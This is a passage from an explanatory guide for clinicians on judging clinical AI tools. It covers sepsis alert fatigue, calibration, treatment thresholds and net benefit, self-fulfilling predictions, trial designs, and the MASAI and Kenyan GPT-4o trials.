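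Clinicians respond less to repeat alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in New York who received reminders about vaccines, tests and similar care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. For example, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

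These reminders did not come from machine-learning models. The study also compared clinicians without changing how many reminders they received, so it doesn't prove that the reminders caused the lower response. But Ancker and colleagues found no similar link between response and the number of patients a clinician saw, and response to newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. Repetition is therefore a more likely cause than a busy schedule or simple familiarity.

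Many of the people who receive sepsis alerts think poorly of them. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians rarely found them accurate or informative. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital where a rule-based sepsis alert appeared whenever someone opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 50 complained of alert fatigue. Of the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 46 said that alerts appeared for patients who were already receiving treatment. Only 14% of invited trainees responded, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to answer.

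### Silencing repeat alerts

The usual remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. The researchers simulated an eight-hour silence at the four health systems. It greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not improve PPV, which stayed low.

Silencing can also hide an important alert. For example, a patient's pulse rises after an operation, and an alert appears at 2 a.m. The nurse finds that the patient is in pain and dismisses the alert. At 5 a.m. the patient develops a fever and the score climbs, but an eight-hour silence blocks any new alert until 10 a.m. When the Tufts researchers simulated a silence of this length, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alerts in patients who later became septic silenced the alerts closer to onset.

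The simulation probably makes silencing look worse than it is, because a nurse who has checked a patient may watch that patient more closely afterwards. A hospital could also end the silence early after a large rise in the score, though this would produce some extra alerts.

Staff need to know how silencing an alert works. At the Pennsylvania hospital, doctors could silence the alert for a time by choosing a reason why the patient didn't need treatment, but the screen didn't show this. Of the trainees who knew about the alert, 45% did not know how to suppress it.

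### What to ask the informatics team

The staff who maintain the hospital's record system can usually obtain the figures a clinician needs, because the system stores the scores, alerts and orders with their times. Useful things to ask for are:

- the current threshold, who chose it, and the tool's sensitivity and PPV at that threshold on the clinician's own ward;
- whether those figures count stays or predictions, and how soon sepsis had to follow for an alert to count as correct;
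- the number of alerts per day on the ward, including repeats, and how many concerned patients already receiving antibiotics;
- how long an alert stays silent after someone dismisses it, whether it is also silent for colleagues, and whether a rising score can bring it back.

If nobody has these figures, a ward can estimate its PPV by following up 50 consecutive alerts. If 6 of the patients have sepsis, the estimated PPV is 12%, although with so few alerts the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 24%. Following up alerts won't reveal the cases the tool missed. To find those, someone has to start from a list of the ward's septic patients and check how many had an alert before treatment began.

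## What a stated risk is worth: calibration and treatment thresholds

Many tools show a percentage, with or without an alert. A doctor needs to know whether that percentage is right before acting on it or repeating it to a patient. To check a tool's calibration, an analyst groups past patients by their stated risk and counts how many in each group had the outcome.

Suppose a score predicts which patients will develop a blood clot in the month after surgery, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 past patients.

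| Stated risk | Patients | Clots expected | Clots observed | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 12 | 2% |
| 10% | 160 | 16 | 8 | 5% |
| 20% | 160 | 32 | 16 | 10% |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 24 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 6% |

The stated risk is twice the observed risk in every group. The score still ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, because patients with higher stated risks had more clots. A surgeon who used it only to choose which 80 patients to see first would never notice the error, but telling a patient that she had a 60% chance of a clot would badly mislead her.

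*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a stated risk of 20% or more, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham. A health service that chose the score with the higher AUROC would have treated almost twice as many men.

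### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot has the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis. If every stated risk is right, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal, where all four of the clot score's points would fall, mean the stated risks are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. A curve can cross the diagonal when a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others.

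Some researchers plot ten groups of equal size, and others draw a smooth curve through all the patients. Grouping can hide errors, because the top tenth may mix patients at 15% with patients at 70%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, prefer a smooth curve with an uncertainty band. Showing how many patients had each stated risk also helps, since the right-hand end of the curve often depends on very few. One suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

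One worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91, which is very good. But almost the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal, which means the model underestimated the risk of cancer across nearly its whole range.

### Average calibration, intercept and slope

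Papers often summarise the plot with a few numbers. The simplest is the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of all the stated risks. For the clot score it is 60/120, or 0.5. For ADNEX it was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The ideal ratio is 1, but a model can also have a ratio of 1 when its stated risks are too high for some patients and too low for others.

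The calibration intercept measures the same average error on the scale of log odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% risk is odds of 0.25. The target for the intercept is 0; a negative value means the stated risks are too high on average, and a positive value means they are too low. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which means the odds of cancer were on average a little over twice the odds implied by its stated risks.

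The calibration slope describes the spread of the predicted risks, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Suppose that a model has a slope of 0.5 and its 50% predictions are correct. Of the patients it puts at 90%, only 75% have the disease, and of those it puts at 10%, 25% do. A doctor who relied on these predictions might treat the first group as almost certainly ill and send the second group home, and would be wrong about a quarter of the patients in each group instead of the expected tenth.

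The usual cause of a slope below 1 is overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training records along with the real ones. A slope above 1 means the risks are too close to the average. ADNEX's risks were too low, but its slope of 0.93 means they had about the right spread. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the curve can be far from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope are perfect, so it is worth asking for the plot itself.

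### Correcting for a different disease frequency

Stated risks are often wrong because the disease is more common in one hospital than in another. If the hospitals differ only in this way, a clinician can correct the risks with a calculator.

Suppose 10% of the patients in a model's training data had the disease, but 4% of patients have it at the hospital using the model. The odds of disease were 10/90, or 0.111, in the training data and are 4/96, or 0.042, at the hospital. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.375, and the clinician multiplies each patient's odds by this number. A stated risk of 30% means odds of 30/70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 0.375 gives odds of 0.161, which convert to a risk of 0.161/1.161, or about 14%.

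High risks shrink proportionally less. A stated 80% becomes 60%, so multiplying every risk by 4/10 would be a mistake.

The correction assumes that patients with the disease have the same mix of input values in both places, and that patients without it do too. This is a good assumption when the developer created the difference in frequency, for example by selecting training data so that half of the patients had the disease. If such a model gives a patient a 50% risk in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the corrected risk is 5%.

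The assumption is much less likely to hold when the difference in disease frequency comes from the patients themselves. If the disease is rarer at the new hospital because its patients are younger, and age is one of the inputs, the model has already lowered their risks and the correction would adjust for age a second time. A quick check is to average the stated risks of local patients. If the average is already about 4%, the risks need no correction for frequency. The correction also fails if the ill patients at the new hospital are less severely ill, or if its staff measure the inputs or define the disease differently.

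Van Calster and colleagues give an example in which correcting for the difference in prevalence would have done harm. Researchers built a model for narrowed heart arteries on patients from 18 centres, of whom 31% had the condition, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The correction would have multiplied the odds by 1.75, raising a stated risk of 50% to 64%. But the model's stated risks in Innsbruck were already too high on average, and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Re-estimating all the model's weights from local data improved its calibration there.

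### Errors that the average hides

A model can be well calibrated in the whole population and wrong for a group within it. Suppose another clot score gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, and 200 of them develop a clot. This point lies on the diagonal of the plot. But 200 of the 1,000 patients have cancer, which makes clots more likely and is not an input to the score. Clots develop in 80 of the patients with cancer (40%) and in 120 of the other 800 (15%). A surgeon who knows that a patient has cancer should not tell her that her risk is 20%.

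No model can be right for every combination of characteristics. The practical remedy is to draw separate calibration plots for the groups that matter, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause. A hospital can do this for a tool already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes such a check at the Mount Sinai health system in New York.

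*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems and compared its AUROC and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity. A doctor cannot tell from these figures whether a score of 30 means the same risk in a Black patient as in a White one.

That score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage. At MetroHealth, only 24% of scores of 35 or more were followed by sepsis later in the stay. If the scores were calibrated risks, at least 35% would have been followed by sepsis.

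### "Confidence" in a single case

Image tools sometimes attach a percentage to a finding, such as "pneumothorax, 92%". This may be only an intermediate number from the model's calculation, rather than the chance that the patient has a collapsed lung. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, and its percentage can be the share of trees that voted for the disease. If 400 of 500 trees do so, the screen shows 80%, whether or not 80% of such patients are ill.

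*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a patient's estimated risk can depend on the method. The researchers fitted five kinds of model to the same six facts about 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the leg. The AUROCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 3% from a random forest, 36% from a logistic regression and 37% from a neural network. The random forest was poorly calibrated, which explains part of the gap, but well-calibrated models also disagreed about some patients. For another patient, the ordinary logistic regression estimated a risk of 1.1% and a slightly different version estimated 2.8%. The researchers used a threshold of 2% to classify patients as having a clot, so the two versions classified this patient differently. They applied the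 models to the same patients they had used to fit them, so the exact figures might differ in new patients.

A 20% risk therefore involves two uncertainties. Nobody knows whether this patient will be one of the 20 in 100, and another reasonable model might have put the risk at 10% or 30%. A tool could show the second uncertainty as a range beside the risk. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues) reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use or publicly available and found that 68 showed a probability without its uncertainty.

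A clinician can test a "confidence" score the same way as a risk, by asking the vendor what share of past findings shown at 90% confidence or more was correct.

### From a risk to a treatment

Whether to treat a patient with a perfectly calibrated risk of 14% depends on the treatment threshold, the risk above which treatment does more good than harm on average. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who needs it and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. At a risk of p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. They are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B, so the threshold is H/(H + B), as *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who uses this threshold accepts up to nine needless treatments for each needed one.

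Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how a drug's effect sets the treatment threshold. Suppose a drug prevents one in ten heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it, and that the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. Among 100 people with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented one in five heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

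This calculation requires the risk without the treatment. A model's training records usually include patients who received the treatment, so its stated risk can be too low for this purpose, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Reasonable people choose different thresholds for the same decision. Researchers asked clinicians from several countries how high the risk of cancer would have to be for them to recommend more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour, and the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, compared with up to 1.5 at a 40% threshold. A patient with a 14% risk who dreads a larger operation may reasonably decline it, while another with the same risk may want it.

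Toolmakers often choose a cut-off without weighing these harms. They explained how they set the boundaries for only 35 of the tools that sorted patients into categories, and Gray and colleagues judged 17 of these boundaries arbitrary. Another 11 came from optimising a statistic, such as the sum of sensitivity and specificity. If a screen shows only "high risk", it is worth finding out what percentage counts as "high".

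### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the tool's right and wrong decisions into one number, using the treatment threshold to weigh them:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and p is the threshold. Suppose the hospital corrects the error in the table by halving every risk from the first clot score, then gives a blood thinner to everyone whose corrected risk is 10% or more. It treats 240 of the 1,000 patients, of whom 40 would have had a clot and 200 would not. Net benefit is 40/1,000 − 200/1,000 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.040 − 0.022 = 0.018.

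The score's net benefit of 0.018 means little until the hospital compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. Treating everyone would give 60 true positives and 940 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.060 − 0.104 = −0.044. Treating no one would give a net benefit of 0, so the score is better than either. Its net benefit is equivalent to finding 18 of the 60 patients who would have had a clot and treating nobody needlessly.

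The same arithmetic shows what poor calibration costs.

| Treatment threshold | Score as supplied | Score with risks halved | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.018 | −0.044 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.010 | 0.010 | −0.175 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, the score selects the same 400 patients whether or not the risks are halved. At 20%, a hospital that used the score as supplied would do worse than one that treated nobody, even though both versions have an AUROC of 0.78.

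Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk so much that doctors would have done better to biopsy every man at elevated risk. The benefit of recalibrating a model varies. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, recalibrating a model that predicts a tumour marker from brain scans raised net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at one threshold. For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, recalibration raised it only from 0.443 to 0.444.

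### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and others for treating everyone and treating no one. The table above gives three points on each line. A clinician reading a published curve first decides which thresholds are reasonable for the treatment, then checks whether the model's line is highest throughout that range. If it is highest in only part of the range, the model's value depends on whose preferences set the threshold.

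When the usual practice is to treat everyone, the gain is easier to understand as the number of treatments avoided. Using ADNEX at a threshold of 10% would have spared 296 women with benign tumours the more extensive operation, but 20 women with cancer would also have gone without it. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, those 20 cancers offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided. The net gain is 116 operations avoided among 894 women, or about 13 per 100.

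A decision curve doesn't help if it covers the wrong thresholds. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* used thresholds within 20 percentage points of the impairment's prevalence, or about 48% to 88%. A doctor with a threshold of 88% would consider a needless follow-up about seven times as bad as a missed case, which is an odd weighting for a screening test.

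Net benefit also leaves out the time and effort of running the tool, unless researchers subtract them. Researchers calculate it as if clinicians treated everyone whose predicted risk is above the threshold and nobody below it.

### What studies report, and what they should

Many studies don't check calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, found that only 12 did. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies on predicting sepsis and its complications after abdominal surgery. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* found a higher share, with 31 of 69 studies giving some measure of calibration.

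*Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* found that some studies report only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for calibration. The test gives a P value, which does not show whether the risks are too high or too low, or by how much. A poorly calibrated model can pass in a small study because there are too few patients to reveal the error. Studies report net benefit even less often. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* found decision curves in 3 of 26 studies, and *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* found none for seven models of infection in dialysis patients.

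Researchers also disagree about which measures a study should have to report. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 measures and lists four items as essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the stated risks of patients with and without the outcome. It advises against some measures, including accuracy. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, although its calibration improved and its net benefit did not fall. The recalibrated model flagged more benign tumours but missed fewer cancers, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

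Other researchers argue that AUROC makes a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare, and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across thresholds. The guidance rejects this measure because it ignores true negatives and changes with the frequency of the disease. That objection is sound for comparing models, but ward staff who want to know what share of their alerts will be false still need the PPV at their own threshold. The guidance allows studies to report PPV as an addition if they also report the share of patients without an alert who do not have the disease.

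Another candidate is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Under the guidance it is acceptable but unnecessary, and *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues that it cannot show whether using a model would improve decisions. Researchers also disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one that has been faster on average, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. That is reasonable when a choice cannot wait, but a hospital can often collect more data before it buys a tool. Vickers helped to invent decision curves and co-wrote the guidance that recommends them, though anyone can check the arithmetic behind them.

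If a vendor supplies no calibration figures, a hospital can make its own table of risk groups from stored risks and recorded outcomes. If it has fewer than the 200 events suggested for a full calibration curve, it can still compare the total number of events with the number the tool predicted. That comparison would have been enough to show that the first clot score was miscalibrated.

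## Whether using the tool has been shown to help patients

A tool can rank patients well and estimate their risks correctly without helping any of them. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*, describe the steps between an accurate output and a benefit to the patient, which accuracy tests don't cover. The clinician has to learn something new from the output and change a decision because of it. The patient then has to receive different care, and that care has to work better than the usual care.

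### How an accurate prediction can fail to help

The clinician may already know what the tool predicts. This is likely when an alert comes after sepsis has begun. In the test by Ostermayer and colleagues, half of the alerts for septic patients came after onset. Susanto and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of machine-learning tools in clinical use. In two of them, which studied sepsis alerts, 55% to 62% of clinicians did not change their view of the patient's risk after the alert.

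A tool can also tell clinicians something new that they can't usefully act on. One tool in the review identified patients with diabetes who were likely to have poorly controlled blood sugar, and suggested ways to help them. Clinicians gave it a median rating of 11 out of 100 for helping them choose the right one of those options. Another tool predicted delirium with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 82%. Most clinicians (68%) called the information useful, but only 19% said they considered it in their decisions.

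Alerts also take time away from other patients. The second Epic model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan. If nurses spent 15 minutes on each, the checks would take more than 12 hours of nursing time a day. Other patients may wait longer for pain relief as a result, and researchers who count outcomes only in septic patients will not detect that delay.

A less accurate tool can still be useful. In a randomised trial with 300 patients, software that diagnosed childhood cataracts was less accurate than expert doctors, but it gave families an answer in 2.8 minutes instead of 8.5.

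### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can also harm patients and look more accurate as a result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital gives it only to patients who are likely to live for another six months. It predicts this with a model based on how fast the tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but these tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help more, and their early deaths make the model look accurate.

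Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%. The numbers are invented.

| Tumour growth | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when all were treated | Treated under the new rule? | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60% | 60 | Yes | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40% | 40 | No | 20 |

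Twenty more patients die within six months, all with a poor predicted outcome. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more, so anyone who monitored only AUROC would call the new rule a success.

A calibration check would at least reveal a change, since patients given a 40% chance of survival now survive only 20% of the time. But if the hospital then refitted the model to its recent patients, the predicted chance would fall to 20%. The model would be well calibrated again, and withholding treatment would look even more reasonable.

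A tool's AUROC can fall even when the tool helps patients. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a complication and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors give the high-risk group a preventive treatment that cuts its risk to 15%. Twenty-five patients avoid the complication, and AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Withdrawing the tool because its AUROC fell would be a mistake.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated before clinicians used it to choose treatments and remains so afterwards, its use has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment did not change, or it changed only for patients in whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so results in practice will be less clear-cut.

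The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use scores this way. In small cell lung cancer, the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. When a bad score leads to less treatment, a clinician should ask for evidence that the treatment doesn't help patients with that score. Evidence that such patients usually die is not enough, because they may have died for lack of treatment.

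### What each study design can show

Clinicians will meet four main designs, listed here from the weakest evidence of benefit to the strongest.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main biases that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Hidden predictions and later outcomes | Cannot show any effect on care |
| Before-and-after comparison | Patients before and after the tool went live | Other changes at the hospital, long-term trends, changes in who gets the diagnosis |
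| Trial that randomises patients | Patients with and without the tool, by chance | Clinicians who treat both groups may apply what the tool taught them to everyone |
| Trial that randomises clusters | Clinicians, wards or hospitals with and without the tool, by chance | Uneven or too few clusters, contact between staff, selective enrolment of patients |

Changes in diagnosis are a particular problem for sepsis alerts. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases in the year before an alert goes live, and 20 of the patients die. The alert prompts more blood tests, so the next year doctors diagnose 100 similar cases and 50 milder ones that they would previously have missed. If 20 patients with similar cases and 2 with milder ones die, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15% even though the alert has saved nobody. In the study of a children's sepsis alert at two emergency departments, recorded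 sepsis rose from 2.8 to 3.4 cases per 1,000 visits after the alert began, so part of the fall in deaths there may have come from milder cases.

Randomising patients removes this problem if researchers follow everyone in both groups, whether or not they get the diagnosis. But the trial will understate the tool's benefit if doctors carry some of the improvement over to patients they see without it. For example, if a tool cuts missed diagnoses from 10% to 6% and half of that improvement carries over, the comparison group's rate falls to 8% and the trial shows only half of the real benefit. Researchers can limit this by randomising clinicians instead of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial of this kind the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use. Such a trial must be larger, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes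 and each one adds less information.

### Deaths after sepsis alerts

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, includes 18 studies that measured deaths. The risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval, 9% to 29%). Overall, 14% of patients died, so if the alerts caused the reduction, they would prevent about three deaths per 100 patients, which would be a large benefit.

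These studies leave doubt about whether alerts help patients. Eleven of the 18 counted only deaths in hospital, and stays were shorter with alerts, so some patients who died after leaving may have been counted as survivors. Admissions to intensive care did not clearly differ. Changes in diagnosis could also have affected any before-and-after comparisons among the studies.

Susanto and colleagues describe one randomised trial in which a tool that predicted sepsis shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths. The trial and the meta-analysis together make it plausible that a sepsis alert can save lives, but neither shows that a particular product does. A hospital has little reason to expect the same benefit if most of its alerts arrive after treatment has begun.

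### The MASAI mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could replace some of this work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with two radiologists reading those that scored 10 and one radiologist reading the rest. The software also helped radiologists detect cancers.

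*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, for 105,915 women individually randomised in 2021 and 2022. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

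| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would not be more than 20% more common with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the upper end was just below the 20% limit. This is good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse than two radiologists. It doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% reduction as an achievement. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, a difference that chance could easily produce.

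The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those would raise sensitivity but expose women to needless treatment.

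The expert panel considers this unlikely to explain the increase, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, slow-growing cancers can also have these features. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the next round should find fewer in those women.

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group. A screening programme that is short of radiologists and currently has two of them read each mammogram could reasonably adopt the arrangement for that reason alone. The trial provides little evidence about the effect of adding the software where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and it does not show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

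### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without the tool, which checked the record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

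The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors judged the events. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the tool group. The researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

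The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Its results make a benefit that large unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare usefully, with 14 patients affected in one group and 17 in the other. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests that detecting a modest effect on these outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers add that many illnesses in primary care get better anyway, which limits how much even good advice can change the outcome.

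Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. The university's headline calls this an improvement in decisions, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may have been in what they wrote rather than what they decided. Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ.

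Officers also often did not follow the advice fully. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the outputs at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the reviewers thought the officer's response unjustified in 72%. A more accurate model would not necessarily lead officers to follow its advice more often.

Before the trial, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 visits in the same network and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with an almost identical tool (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The researchers worked for Penda Health, OpenAI and the county government. The trial did not confirm the higher recovery rate that someone might have expected from this study alone.

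### When there are only accuracy data

Most tools have not been tested in a randomised trial. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

In their careful study *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases and scored the plans from 0 to 100 against requirements set by senior doctors. Average scores were 53 without help, 61 with a search of reference material, and 66 with an AI system that drew on the same material. The reference search alone therefore provided much of the improvement over unaided work. The physicians wrote fuller plans with help, but nobody treated a patient according to them.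 The study therefore did not measure patient outcomes, and Wang and colleagues call for studies of patient care.

With evidence of this kind, a clinician should conclude that the benefit is unknown, but that doesn't always rule out using the tool. Good local accuracy may be enough if an effective treatment exists for the patients the tool finds, wrong outputs are easy to check, and nobody loses care because of them. A tool that reads retinal photographs comes close to meeting these conditions when its output leads to an examination by an eye specialist. Clinicians need much stronger evidence when the tool replaces a human check or its output leads staff to withhold treatment, because errors can then go unnoticed.

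### Whether trials are too slow

Many developers change their tools every few months. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomised trials suit such tools poorly, because the trials are slow and their fixed design cannot accommodate a changing algorithm. Both trials above illustrate the problem. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software, and version 2.1 now exists. OpenAI had released much newer models than GPT-4o by the time the Kenyan results appeared, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment.

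Some trials are quick, however. The Kenyan researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. Publication took nearly another year, a delay that a faster journal or an early public report could have shortened. MASAI needed two years of follow-up because interval cancers take that long to appear, and no change in trial design would make them appear sooner.

Researchers can also run the trialled version and a new version on the same stored cases to check whether the trial's result is likely to hold for the new one. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer mammography software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The new version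 seems no worse than the one in MASAI, but it was no better at flagging the cancers that radiologists had missed. Such a comparison can't show whether radiologists will respond to the new version in the same way.

Another option is to test a way of working and let the software change during the trial. A hospital that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which wards get it first, then compare outcomes using its ordinary records. The result would apply to the tool as the hospital maintains it, including updates. Large trials are possible. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 randomised trials with almost 1.7 million patients.

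Frequent updates make a vendor's accuracy figures for last year's version just as out of date as a trial of it. The problem is greatest for trials of outcomes that take years, such as deaths from cancer. A trial of the current version will rarely exist for these outcomes, so a clinician has to rely on a trial of an older version and a direct comparison of the two versions.

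## How a tested tool goes wrong in daily use

A tool that did well in a trial or a local test can still fail on an unusual patient or after something changes at the hospital. Its results often still look normal, so the people using it have to spot the failure without seeing inside the model.

### Patients outside the intended use

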